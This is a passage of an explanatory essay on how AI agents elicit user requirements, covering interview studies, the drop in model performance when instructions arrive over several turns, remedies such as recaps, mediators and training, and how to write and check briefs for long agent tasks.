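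Su and colleagues also asked 26 of the participants four fixed follow-up questions. Predictions were 39.4% accurate with these questions and 40.2% accurate with the adaptive ones, a difference that was not significant. For 85% of the wrong predictions, another model found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. The transcripts did help GPT-5 guess people's personality types.

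GATE's questions, by contrast, were about the same kind of decision that the model later had to predict. This suggests that the agent with the shared drive should ask about particular files and what people use them for. It can't infer from the user's general caution whether anyone needs the rejected drafts.

### Finding preferences or making them

A user who says they want to keep the drafts may have decided this on the spot. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering rather than simply reporting existing ones. Two ways of asking that should logically give the same ranking can give opposite ones.

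Lichtenstein and Slovic's book *The Construction of Preference* gives the example of people who are offered two bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize. Many choose the first but put a higher price on the second. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if the method of asking can reverse their order.

An agent's interview questions could create the preferences they seem to reveal. The answers to "Which folders should I keep?" and "Which folders can I delete?" should divide the drive in the same way. But a user who has never thought about the drafts might leave them out of both answers, so the agent would delete them if it had asked the first question and keep them if it had asked the second.

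Li and colleagues checked whether GATE had influenced its participants. For each test case, they compared the share of interviewed people who said yes with the share among people who had written a prompt. The shares were similar, so the researchers concluded that the interviews had not shifted people's judgments.

This check could have missed quite a lot. It compared groups, so if an interview made some people stricter and others more lenient, the changes would cancel out. Nobody judged the same cases before and after an interview. The comparison group had also just spent up to five minutes writing about their preferences, which could have changed those preferences too. A better test would include people who neither wrote nor were interviewed, and ask everyone to judge the cases again a week later.

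The social media experiment did find a shift. Everyone wrote their first description before Popowski and colleagues assigned them to a group, so the original feeds should have been about equally good. Yet people who were interviewed rated the posts in those feeds lower than the group with written instructions, whose odds of giving a higher rating were 1.36 times as great. The interviewed group also gave lower ratings than the other group to their new feed, so seeing a better feed beside the original probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made people more exacting by getting them to think harder about what they wanted.

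That can be a good outcome. Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, points out that if people construct their preferences, the process for eliciting them matters. A single prompt is also an elicitation process, and it favours whatever the user thinks of first. The user with the shared drive will eventually have to form a view about the drafts, and it is better to do that after hearing about the designer than after the agent has deleted the files.

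This defence works only if the interview gives the user relevant facts and the freedom to disagree. An agent could check an important answer by asking about the same choice in a different way. If the two answers conflict, the user probably hasn't decided yet, and the agent should choose the option it can undo.

### Leading questions, menus and tired users

*SparkMe* (2026), an AI interviewer for research, defines a question as leading if it introduces new content, presupposes something or evaluates the person's answer. By this strict standard, it is leading to mention a cat to someone who said only "pet", or to ask about rejected drafts before the user has brought them up. Researchers therefore try to avoid introducing new content, but that is what makes an interview useful to someone who hasn't worked out what they want.

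Much of the conflict arises because the two kinds of interviewer have different aims. A researcher wants to know what people think without help, while an agent's purpose is to do work that the user will be happy with. But an agent can push a user towards something they don't need. In the LLMREI interviews, GPT-4o suggested features such as loyalty programmes, and Korn and colleagues noticed that its suggestions sometimes changed the direction of the conversation. When asked how a customer would make a booking, one participant replied "I'm not really sure, could you help me with that?", and the interviewer described the whole process for them. Any requirement the participant then accepted would have been mostly GPT-4o's idea.

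A second version of the interviewer, with longer instructions, made fewer suggestions. It did not find significantly fewer requirements, so an interviewer may be able to suggest less without missing much. An interviewer can start with an open question and offer ideas only when the user runs out. It can also record which requirements the user raised and which they merely accepted, to help decide which to drop first if two conflict.

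Menus are quicker to answer than open questions, but the agent chooses the options. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found another possible problem in an experiment with 180 people. Each participant asked an assistant for help with everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. Half first answered two questions with two options each, such as whether they would install the lock themselves. In two out of three cases, the assistant's plan broke a stated requirement. For example, one plan included a lock that would arrive in two weeks, though the user needed it installed within one.

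| | With questions | Without questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time reviewing the plan | 55 seconds | 81 seconds |
| All plans accepted unchanged | 60% | 46% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 52% | 39% |

People who had answered questions also accepted 60% of faulty plans when the fault was in a part they had been asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. They may have felt that the assistant understood them and so checked less carefully. However, their plans followed their answers, while the other group got options chosen at random. Some of the extra acceptance may therefore have come from plans that suited people better, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Either explanation gives an agent that acts on the plan a reason to repeat the user's firm limits before starting, including those that no question covered.

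A menu of answers keeps a question easy to answer, and people can still be allowed to reply in their own words. GATE's participants could reply to a yes-or-no question however they liked. One said they wanted to allow subdomains in email addresses but not the plus sign, an exception that GPT-4 hadn't offered.

Long interviews also tire people. When participants told the LLMREI interviewer that they were short of time or had lost interest, it quickly ended the conversation. This saved them time, but it sometimes meant skipping the closing summary or the question about who else to consult. In the shared drive case, that question might have led the agent to the designer.

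It is better to ask the most important questions first. Jin and colleagues counted the hidden requirements each interviewer found and also scored how early it found them, from 0 to 1. OntoAgent scored 0.59 for earliness, and the best of the other interviewers scored 0.49. If several questions about one aspect turn up nothing, OntoAgent asks whether the user has any other needs there, and moves on if they say no. But when Jin and colleagues built the map from 20 example websites of each type, the earliness score was slightly lower than with smaller maps, probably because there were more possible questions to choose from.

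## Why agents do worse when instructions arrive in pieces

An interview spreads the user's requirements over many messages, and language models often do much worse with instructions given this way than with the same information given all at once. This is the strongest evidence against gathering context through conversation, because even an interview that uncovers every requirement could lead to worse work than a single complete prompt would.

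### The same instruction, whole and in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split each of 600 instructions from existing tests into small pieces. One instruction was a school maths problem about how long Jay needs to get 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours.

The split version starts with the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The other facts arrive one at a time: he is fighting his sister, he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he needs 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it gets the melting rate will probably answer three hours.

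The main experiment compared three ways of delivering each instruction:

- Whole: the model gets the original text in one message.
- Split: a simulated user reveals at most one piece per message, and the model can reply however it likes after each.
- Joined: the model gets all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list.

The joined version shows whether splitting the instructions lost information or made the wording confusing. In the split version, nobody told the model that more details were coming. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out, so a model could answer wrongly several times and still succeed.

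Fifteen models attempted six kinds of task: writing Python functions, database queries and commands for other software, solving maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising documents. Each model ran each instruction ten times in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Splitting the instructions lowered scores by 39% on average. When the pieces were joined in a single list, models kept 95.1% of their score on whole instructions, so information lost in the splitting explains little of the drop. When writing software commands, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.8 out of 100 with whole instructions, 98.1 with joined ones and 36.3 with split ones.

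Laban and colleagues divided 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and tested two models. Both models did worse with as few as two pieces, and dividing the instructions further made little difference.

Translation was an exception. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated documents about as well when they received two sentences at a time as when they received the whole text at once. A new sentence rarely changes the translation of earlier ones, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer. The penalty should therefore be largest when a late requirement affects work the model has already done. In the shared drive example, an agent that hears about the forbidden folder last could have to change its whole plan for freeing space.

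### Good runs and bad runs

Laban and colleagues also measured how much a model's scores varied between runs of the same instruction. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of those scores, which shows the model's performance in a good run, and unreliability as the 90th percentile minus the 10th. A model that scores 100 in six of ten runs and 0 in the other four averages 60, with an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A model that scores 60 every time has the same average, but an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0.

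Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. The best and worst runs of the same split instruction were about 50 points apart on average. So the models could still do most of the tasks, but much less dependably. Turning the randomness setting down to its lowest value didn't fix this. GPT-4o's unreliability was then 2.8 points on whole instructions and around 30 on split ones.

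The researchers looked through the conversations for causes and found four patterns:

- Models answered too early. In the maths and Python tasks, conversations where the first answer came in the first fifth of the exchange scored 30.9 on average. Those where it came in the last fifth scored 64.4.
- Models built on their earlier wrong answers instead of starting again. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer after a split conversation than after a whole instruction.
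- Models neglected the middle of the conversation. When they summarised documents that had arrived over eight messages, 20% of their citations were to documents from the last message, compared with 8% for the second and third.
- Models wrote too much. On five of the six tasks, conversations with the shortest replies scored 10–50% higher than those with the longest. Laban and colleagues suspect that long replies contain more assumptions, which a model can later confuse with the user's requirements.

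These patterns are correlations. A hard problem might cause both a long reply and a wrong answer, so later researchers tested some of these explanations by changing the conversations.

### Repeating everything at the end

An obvious remedy is to repeat the user's requirements. Laban and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on the four tasks with clear right and wrong answers.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
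| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| Joined in one list | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| Split | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Split, with each message repeating all earlier pieces | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| Split, with a final message repeating all the pieces | 76.6 | 66.5 |

The final recap recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss. GPT-4o scored 14 points higher on the joined list, which contained the same information. The main difference was that the recap came after a conversation that included the model's own wrong answers, and a complete list of requirements wasn't enough to make the model disregard those answers.

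### How newer models compare

The newest models in that experiment came out in spring 2025, and none worked as an agent. They couldn't run tools, read compiler errors or change files that persist between messages. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore treats the 39% drop as evidence that models commit to early assumptions, but not as an estimate of how much worse coding agents perform. An agent that can test its program may discover a wrong assumption without the user's help, although by then it may have built several files on that assumption.

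Newer chat models still lose some performance. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same six kinds of task on five models and scored them from 0 to 1. These are the average losses, converted to points out of 100:

| Model | Points lost when instructions were split |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
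| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

Luna lost less than the much older GPT-4o, but the improvement is modest for models so far apart in ability. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete prompts but didn't have the smallest loss, so a model's score on complete prompts doesn't reliably predict how well it will handle a conversation.

In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) found smaller losses in systems that search a collection of documents before answering. They took 750 questions that require combining several facts, such as the start date of a television series set in a particular state's largest city, and split each one across several messages. Ten models answered them in 1.5 million simulated conversations. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely an answer's wording matches the correct answer. When the search used all the user's messages so far, splitting lowered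 scores by 11.7% on average.

Luna's score fell by 5.4 points, from 57.4 to 52.0, while Gemma-4-31B's fell by only 0.7. But Gemma's unreliability nearly doubled, from 7.6 to 15.0, because its best runs improved and its worst runs got worse. Across all the models, unreliability rose by 47%. A user who sees only one run might therefore notice a problem that doesn't show up in the average score.

The study separates two causes. The first is that rewording a question changes which documents the search finds. With simple keyword search, scores fell by 11.7 points even when the model got all the parts of the question as a list in a single message. Systems that first used a language model to pick out names or keywords lost only 1.4 to 2.8 points from the same change.

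Second, models had trouble combining what they found. Handa and Azad found that even when both the whole and the split version of a conversation had retrieved every document needed, the split version scored 11.6 points lower.

A final recap, tested with three of the models, recovered 92–123% of the loss in the systems that picked out names or keywords first, but only 7–39% in the others. For an agent that searches, the recap's wording therefore matters as well as its completeness.

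These losses vary too much by model and task for any one of them to be a reliable estimate of how much worse current agents do when instructions arrive over several messages. A model probably has less earlier work to undo when it is giving short factual answers than when it is writing a program.

### Do a model's own replies mislead it?

If models get lost because they rely on their early answers, removing those answers should help. In 2,973 completed split conversations, Li and colleagues replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages unchanged, and had the same model write its final reply again.

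Without the models' own replies, the average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7, a small gain compared with the losses in the table above. Results varied widely. Scores for writing software commands rose by 22.3 points, while scores for Python fell by 13.3, perhaps because the earlier drafts contained useful work. DeepSeek's score fell by 14.9 points. Among tasks with clear right and wrong answers, the change fixed 50.9% of the failures but caused 14.7% of the successes to fail.

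The benefit doesn't seem to come from shortening the conversation. In a smaller comparison, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" to match the word count of each original reply, and scores rose by nearly the same amount as with the single word.

They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where splitting the instructions had hurt the result. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the score. On average, replacing a reply helped for 31.5% of the replies in a conversation, made no difference for 57.6% and did harm for 10.8%. How close a reply was to the end hardly predicted the effect of replacing it. Some of the improvement was luck, because the model also rewrote everything after the edited reply. In a check on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, editing a reply still did 8.5 points better than rerunning the rest of the conversation without the edit.

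*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) also found that removing a model's earlier replies recovered part of the performance lost on maths problems. In real conversations, models often did about as well without their earlier replies, partly because many follow-up messages could be answered on their own.

A model's own replies can therefore mislead it. Deleting them all is a crude remedy and leaves most of the drop in performance, so early answers are probably not the whole explanation.

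### The simulated user who never objects

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the worse performance to how models interpret the user. When a model guesses that Jay needs three hours, the simulated user gives the next fact without correcting the guess. The model may treat this as approval and add the new fact to its existing answer. Liu and colleagues think guessing early is reasonable for a model trained to be helpful, since most users prefer a provisional answer to a series of questions.

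They separate understanding a request from carrying it out:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C)

C is the conversation so far, R is a possible response, and each I is something the user might want. P(I | C) is the probability the model assigns to that intent after reading the conversation, and P(R | I) is the probability of the response if that is the intent. Σ means summing over all possible intents. A model can carry out clear requests very well and still fail because it gives too much weight to the wrong intent.

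Liu and colleagues argue that larger models and better training can't solve this alone. When users leave something out, a model assumes they want what an average user would want, and a more capable model only predicts that average more accurately. They propose adding a second model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator rewrites the conversation as one explicit request in the user's voice, and the assistant works from that request.

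The mediator follows a short list of rules written by another model, which compares failed conversations with the original, complete instructions for the same tasks and works out what the mediator should do differently. One rule is to take numbers and details only from the user and ignore the assistant's speculation. Another is to assume the user is dissatisfied with the previous solution unless they explicitly approved it.

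| Model | Whole | Split | Split, with mediator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The mediator, which turned what the user said into an instruction, recovered a little over half of the performance GPT-5.2 had lost and about three fifths of what the other models had lost. Recording what the user said helped much less. An ordinary summary raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 54.7 and made its database queries worse, while a system that stored facts about the user and retrieved them when needed reached 56.5.

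These results support the idea that interpretation is a large part of the problem, but the theoretical argument goes too far. It explains why a model guesses wrongly when information is missing. By the last message of a split conversation, the model has all the information, and models can usually work out what to do when they get the same pieces in a single list.

It seems that simply joining the user's messages into a list would have worked at least as well as the mediator. In the original experiment, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 on joined lists for the same four kinds of task, compared with 73.9 with the mediator, although the two studies ran the test somewhat differently. The list can work this well because Laban and colleagues wrote each piece to make sense on its own. Real users send replies like "yes, the second one", which mean nothing in a list, so a mediator may be more useful with them.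 Nobody has shown this yet, because Liu and colleagues' mediator learned its rules from the simulated user's conversations and was then tested with the same simulated user.

Real people also object more than simulated ones, as the airline and retail tasks showed. Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse than their simulations, since real users may never give all the information. But if silence misleads models, users who say "no, that's wrong" should get better results. A user who has left an agent to work overnight can't object, so the agent would have to treat silence as neither approval nor rejection.

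### Teaching a model to wait

*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) shows that training can close most of the gap in small models. The model first learns from example conversations to wait or ask for a missing detail, and to answer only when it has everything. The researchers then give the original model the joined list and the model being trained the split conversation, and adjust the trained model until its final answer resembles the original's, word by word.

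They also tested whether a simple instruction would be enough. The "told to wait" column shows the original model's scores when the prompt told it not to answer until the user had stated every value it needed. All the scores are for maths problems.

| Model | Joined | Split | Split, told to wait | Split, after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 29.4 | 60.4 |
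| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 31.3 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 54.1 | 78.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 61.3 | 77.1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 67.9 | 82.4 |

Training recovered 75–100% of the loss, while telling the models to wait made three of the five worse. Adding a separate judge that allowed an answer only when it classified the information as complete lowered every score. Models can also wait too long. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B gave no answer in 22.2% of conversations, even after the user had revealed everything. Training reduced this to 3.3%.

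The first stage alone, which taught Llama 3.1 8B to wait, raised its score from 44.7 to 55.6, closing about 40% of the gap. The model needed the second stage to learn to combine scattered pieces as well as it combined pieces in a list.

This success counts against the claim that better training can't solve the problem, since the models learned nothing about any particular user. In a small test, the trained Llama 3.1 8B was almost as accurate when a user gave a wrong number and later corrected it (69.5%) as when there were no such corrections (71.0%). But these are small models that were already old in 2026, and the main test had only 103 maths problems. The smallest model also lost 7.6 points on joined lists.

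### What follows for interviews

These experiments give the single prompt an advantage that it often lacks in practice, because the whole instruction contains everything the model needs. A user who hasn't thought of the rejected drafts can't put them in a prompt, so without an interview the agent would get an incomplete one. A model that received only the first piece of the snowball problem couldn't solve it at all. The experiments therefore measure how much worse models do when information arrives in pieces, but not how much an interview helps by uncovering information that the prompt would have left out. *Ambig-SWE* showed both effects, since asking questions recovered only some of the performance that agents lost when they were given vague summaries.

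Unlike the models in these tests, an interviewer asks its questions before anyone starts work, so it has no early answer to stick to. *SpecPath* (2026) comes closest to testing this with coding agents. The agents received their requirements either directly or through conversations that led to the same final requirements, and wrote no code until they had them all. They met the final requirements in 78.8% of cases when given them directly and in 78.7% on average after the conversations.

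This is encouraging, but individual tasks can succeed after one conversation and fail after another even when the averages are equal, and *SpecPath* found that results could depend on the path the conversation took. For weaker models, waiting longer to answer doesn't seem to be enough. In the original experiment, even the conversations where models answered latest averaged 64.4 on maths and Python, while the same models averaged about 76 on joined lists. Replacing their earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and training them to wait also left much of the loss.

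The 39% drop is therefore weak evidence against interviewing users, though it is a good reason to be careful about what the agent works from afterwards. The advice that follows is an inference, because no experiment covered here compared agents working for hours from an interview transcript with agents working from a written statement of the same interview.

When the questions are finished, the agent should get the results of the interview as one statement, preferably without the conversation above it. The best evidence for this is that GPT-4o scored 14 points higher with the joined list than with the final recap. The same model can conduct the interview and do the work, as long as it starts the work afresh from the written statement.

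The statement has to include the context needed to understand each answer. Suppose the interviewer asks whether anyone would miss the rejected drafts, and the user replies "Yes, probably the designer". The reply is useless without the question, so the statement should tell the agent to keep the rejected drafts because the designer may still use them. It should leave out the interviewer's guesses but include any suggestions the user accepted, which would be lost under a rule to ignore everything the interviewer wrote.

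The statement should also contain only the user's latest decisions. *SpecPath* points out that requirements can change during a conversation while the earlier messages remain. If the user first says to delete files older than two years and later decides to archive them, a complete list of their answers would contain both instructions. If the agent has to search, the statement should keep the user's exact names for files and projects, since rewording them can change what the search finds.

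Finally, some questions may still be open when the interview ends. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends listing them alongside the settled requirements, and warns that rewriting a discussion does harm when it "silently turns ambiguity into authority". If the user said only that the designer would probably miss the drafts, the agent should learn that the user isn't sure, rather than receive a rule that nobody may ever move them. It can then leave the drafts alone and ask the designer.

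## Written briefs and how a user can check them

When an interview produces a brief, the agent works from the brief alone, so details left out of it don't reach the agent. The user therefore needs to check that the brief is right before a long job starts, but reading it through and saying "yes" is a weak check.

### The parts of a brief

Briefs have no standard form. Anthropic's *Capture intent*, a guide to starting software projects with Claude, recommends a short file covering the problem, the proposed outcome, the people and systems it affects, the constraints and the open questions. The guide's example file is under a hundred words long. In it, an insurance worker wants customers to be able to look up their claims online, because phone staff spend roughly a third of their call time giving updates on claims.

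In its documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic adds that the most useful specs say what is out of scope and end with a check that the result works. Put together, these suggest six parts. After an interview, the brief for the shared drive might look like this:

| Part | Brief for the shared drive |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | The team has to upload a video on Friday, and the drive has no room for it. |
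| Result wanted | At least 200 GB free by Thursday evening. Move files that nobody has opened for six months to the archive disk. |
| Side constraints | Don't touch the Contracts folder. Delete nothing until I confirm. |
| Out of scope | Renaming files, or reorganising the folders that stay. |
| Open decisions | The designer may still use the drafts the client rejected. Leave them in place until the designer replies. |
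| Test of completion | The drive shows 200 GB free, every moved file opens from the archive disk, and Contracts is unchanged. |

Stating the purpose helps most when the plan fails. If the old files come to only 150 GB, an agent that was told about the video can suggest storing it elsewhere, while an agent that was told only the target might start moving newer files. The out-of-scope line keeps the agent from taking on work nobody asked for.

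People easily leave out open decisions, because a document looks more finished without them. In Anthropic's *Requirements and design*, the next guide in the series, Claude turns the insurance file into a fuller spec. The original file contained an unanswered question about whether outside loss adjusters, who assess claims, also needed access. Claude leaves them out for now, lists the question as unresolved and assigns it to the security team. Claude also reports that two company rules conflict. One requires a date next to every claim status, and the other forbids presenting a payment date as a commitment. Claude proposes the label "Estimated date" and leaves the choice to the compliance team. If Claude had silently followed one rule, the spec would have read more smoothly, but the reviewer would have had no reason to object.

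### An interview, a spec and a fresh session

For larger features in Claude Code, Anthropic recommends this procedure:

1. The user writes a minimal prompt with a short description of the feature and asks Claude to interview them.
2. Claude asks about technical details, the user interface, unusual cases and trade-offs, including things the user may not have considered.
3. Claude writes a spec from the answers, and the user spends time making it precise.
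4. The user starts a new session, which works from the spec without the interview above it.

Anthropic advises skipping the plan if the user could describe the code change in one sentence. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code and introduced its question tool, gives more detail on the interview in Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026). He tells Claude to ask one question at a time and to favour questions whose answers would change the program's overall structure, which is an informal way of ranking questions by their value.

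Anthropic recommends the fresh session mainly because a model performs worse as its context window fills. Claude may start to forget earlier instructions or make more mistakes. An interview also leaves rejected ideas and half-answers in the context that the agent doesn't need. Anthropic similarly advises users to start again with a better prompt after two failed corrections on the same point. Both the user and the agent can still consult a written spec after the interview.

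Anthropic says these patterns worked for its own teams and for other engineers, but it gives no measurements. Some experiments already described support individual steps. Interviews improved people's social media feeds, and models did nearly as well with requirements joined into a list as with the original instruction. But *SpecPath* found that coding agents did equally well on average after a conversation, provided they wrote no code until it ended. Starting a fresh session may therefore help less than interviewing the user and waiting to write code.

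A fresh session can also expose gaps in the brief, because the new agent knows only what the brief says about the task. The user can ask it to list its questions before it starts. If it asks something the interview already covered, that answer is missing from the brief. If it has no questions, the brief may be complete, or the agent may be about to fill in missing details by guessing.

### What armies put in their orders

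Armies have long had to write instructions for people who will be out of reach when the plan goes wrong. According to the Modern War Institute's *The Commander's Path to Victory*, a "commander's intent" states what subordinates must do and why. For example, a commander might order them to take a hill so that they can cover the unit below. If they can't take the hill, they know to look for another way to cover the unit.

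*Mission Command* (Stewart, 2009) traces this idea partly to the Prussian army, where officers did not have to follow inappropriate orders. One junior officer defended a tactical error by saying he had treated a superior's order as if it came from the king. Prince Frederick Charles replied that the king had made him a major because he would "know when not to obey his orders".

Stewart also describes how the psychologist Gary Klein divided intent statements into seven components: the higher purpose, the desired outcome, the sequence of the plan, the reasons for the plan, key decisions, constraints, and "anti-goals", or outcomes to avoid. Klein looked for these in 35 statements from US Army exercises. Only eight included the higher purpose, while details of the plan made up more than a third of the text. This may be partly because the exercises didn't simulate the higher levels of command.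 But people writing briefs for agents could easily leave out the purpose too, since steps are easier to write down than reasons.

Anti-goals were the least common component in Klein's sample, and Australian officers in another survey rated them least important. But an agent probably needs them more than a soldier does. Stewart repeats a comparison of intent to an iceberg, in which the stated part sits on top of a much larger body of shared training and expectations. A new agent session has general knowledge of how offices work, but not of the particular team's habits.

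A good officer may disregard an order when the purpose requires it, but the user doesn't want an agent to decide that the video justifies emptying Contracts. The brief should therefore state that the agent may change the plan but not the side constraints. The Modern War Institute also warns against giving two priorities without ranking them, such as taking the hill and losing no soldiers. The shared-drive brief has this fault because it omits what the agent should do if it can't free 200 GB without deleting anything. Adding "If these conflict, stop and tell me how much space you found" would fix this.

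After giving an order, a military commander checks that subordinates have understood it. *Backbriefs*, an appendix to a US Army manual, describes two stages. Straight after the order, subordinates repeat what the commander wants them to do and why. Later, they explain how they intend to do it. Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose* describes a similar "confirmation brief", which lets the commander look for discrepancies between their own plans and their subordinates' plans.

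An agent can do the same by restating the task and then proposing a plan, as Claude Code does in Plan Mode. But the army manual warns that a back-brief reveals fewer problems than a hands-on rehearsal, and that many units rely on back-briefs alone. For an agent, a rehearsal could be a trial run on a copy of one folder.

### Long, outdated and premature briefs

A more complete brief is also longer, and the agent may then overlook important rules. Claude Code, for example, reads a file of standing instructions called CLAUDE.md at the start of every session. Anthropic reports that Claude ignores important rules when this file is too long, and recommends deleting any line whose removal wouldn't cause mistakes.

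Shorter instructions have also worked better in system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reports Shihipar's account of cutting the Claude Code system prompt by 80% for the newest models because the old version's examples and prohibitions had constrained them too tightly. Willison also quotes OpenAI guidance that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its internal coding tests. This is only indirect evidence about briefs, because a system prompt has to suit every task, and a detail that clutters it might be necessary in a brief for one task.

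The best way to protect a firm limit is to enforce it in a way that doesn't depend on how the agent reads the brief. Claude Code users can set up a hook, a script that runs automatically at a fixed point in the agent's work and can, for instance, block any change to a particular folder. On the shared drive, the user could give the agent an account that doesn't have permission to change the Contracts folder. The brief should still mention the folder so that the agent doesn't waste time planning to empty it.

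Cat Wu, also of the Claude Code team, suggests looking for cases where an instruction is wrong. The team had told Claude to always verify changes to the user interface, which was good advice about 90% of the time but not when a user wanted one word changed quickly. "Delete nothing until I confirm" has a similar flaw because, read literally, it covers temporary files the agent created.

Briefs also go out of date. A colleague may start working in an old folder the day after the interview, or the agent may discover that half the "old" files feed a report the team still uses. Shihipar warns that Claude will follow overly specific instructions even when it would do better to change course. Shihipar therefore has Claude keep a file of notes while it works. If an unexpected case forces Claude to depart from the plan, it should choose the conservative option, record it and carry on. That works for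 code that the user will review before using, but on a shared drive the agent should stop and ask before it does anything irreversible. The notes will also omit any departure that Claude didn't notice.

A brief can also commit the user to decisions they weren't ready to make. Wu told Willison that product managers used to spend six months agreeing on requirements and write a thorough spec before any coding began. Getting from an idea to a working feature used to take six to twelve months, and now takes perhaps a week. When features can be built this quickly, a document may be a slow way to find out what people want.

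### When a prototype works better

Wu's best example is remote control, a feature that lets people use their phones to direct a Claude Code session running on their own computers. Wu didn't need the feature and so didn't see the point of it. After the release, many users said that in the evening they plug in their laptop, lock the screen and work from the couch by phone. An interview with Wu would not have uncovered this use. The Claude Code team now releases features to Anthropic's own employees first and ships the ones people keep using.

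Shihipar's field guide makes the same case for an individual user rather than a crowd. Users have some wishes so obvious to them that they would never write them down, and others that they recognise only when they see them. Shihipar finds visual design hard to describe, so asks Claude for a page with four very different designs and reacts to them. For a new toolbar, Claude mocks up the layout with fake data before changing the real program. A small change to a spec can require very different code, and agents can struggle to undo work they have done, so it helps to discover these wishes early.

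But a prototype helps only if the user can judge it. When Shihipar was editing a video that looked muted, Claude produced several versions with different colour grading. Shihipar didn't know what good grading looked like, so he couldn't choose and asked Claude to explain the subject instead. A prototype also may not show everything a change would affect. For the shared drive, it might be a list of the files the agent proposes to move. The user would probably notice a familiar file on the list, but the list wouldn't show that the designer still borrows from the rejected drafts.

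A written brief seems to be the better place for behaviour and limits, and a prototype for anything the user has to see. Wu said that when a prompt spells out how a feature should behave, Claude usually builds it that way, although the spacing may be off and the result isn't yet "delightful". Shihipar gives the new session both the spec and the prototype. Wu and Shihipar are describing their own experience with a tool they build and sell, and neither offers a measured comparison.

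### Why a user's approval is weak evidence

Most procedures, with or without a prototype, end with the user reading and approving the brief. Anthropic's guides ask the author to correct anything Claude misunderstood. This assumes that the author will notice any misunderstandings, but people tend to overestimate how clearly their thoughts come across to others, a tendency psychologists call the illusion of transparency.

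In 1990, the psychologist Elizabeth Newton asked people to choose from 25 familiar songs and tap out the rhythm for a listener. Listeners rarely identified the song, and the tappers greatly overestimated how often they would. The tappers presumably heard the tune in their heads, while the listeners heard only the taps.

People have the same trouble with words. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) had people say ambiguous sentences aloud while trying to convey one particular meaning. In "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", for instance, either person could be on the bicycle. Speakers expected listeners to understand them more often than the listeners did. According to the University of Chicago Chronicle, speakers believed their intonation had made the meaning clear even after the researchers warned them about the ambiguity.

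Other participants, who learned what the speaker meant before overhearing the sentences, didn't systematically overestimate the speaker's success. So knowing the intended meaning isn't enough to produce the illusion, and being the speaker seems to contribute. If the same is true of writing, a colleague who knows what the user wants may judge the user's brief more accurately than the user can.

Having the user read a brief that Claude wrote may not help much, because the user still reads "old files" with particular files in mind. Readers and listeners can also overestimate how well they understand. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italian speakers overestimated their understanding more when they heard Spanish than when they heard a Chinese dialect, and Mandarin speakers did the reverse. Familiar-sounding language made people more confident, which led them to overestimate. A brief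 that repeats the user's own phrases might cause the same false confidence, although hearing a foreign language is quite different from reading a summary of your own wishes.

Users may also stop reading. Anthropic says that by the tenth permission request, "you're just clicking through". In the experiment on everyday decisions, people who had answered an assistant's questions accepted more faulty plans than people who hadn't. An interview may leave users less able to check the brief it produces.

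### Restating the task

Hospitals face a similar problem when staff hand over patients at shift changes. In one study, for 60% of patients, the incoming intern didn't recognise what the departing intern considered the most important information, even though the departing interns rated their handovers as high quality.

Medicine has two common checks. In a read-back, the listener repeats the message, such as a test result given over the phone, and the speaker confirms or corrects it. In a teach-back, a clinician asks the patient to explain the instructions in their own words, such as when they will take each pill. A read-back catches a misheard number, but someone can repeat a sentence perfectly without understanding it. The study of interns shows why such checks are needed, but not how much either one would have helped.

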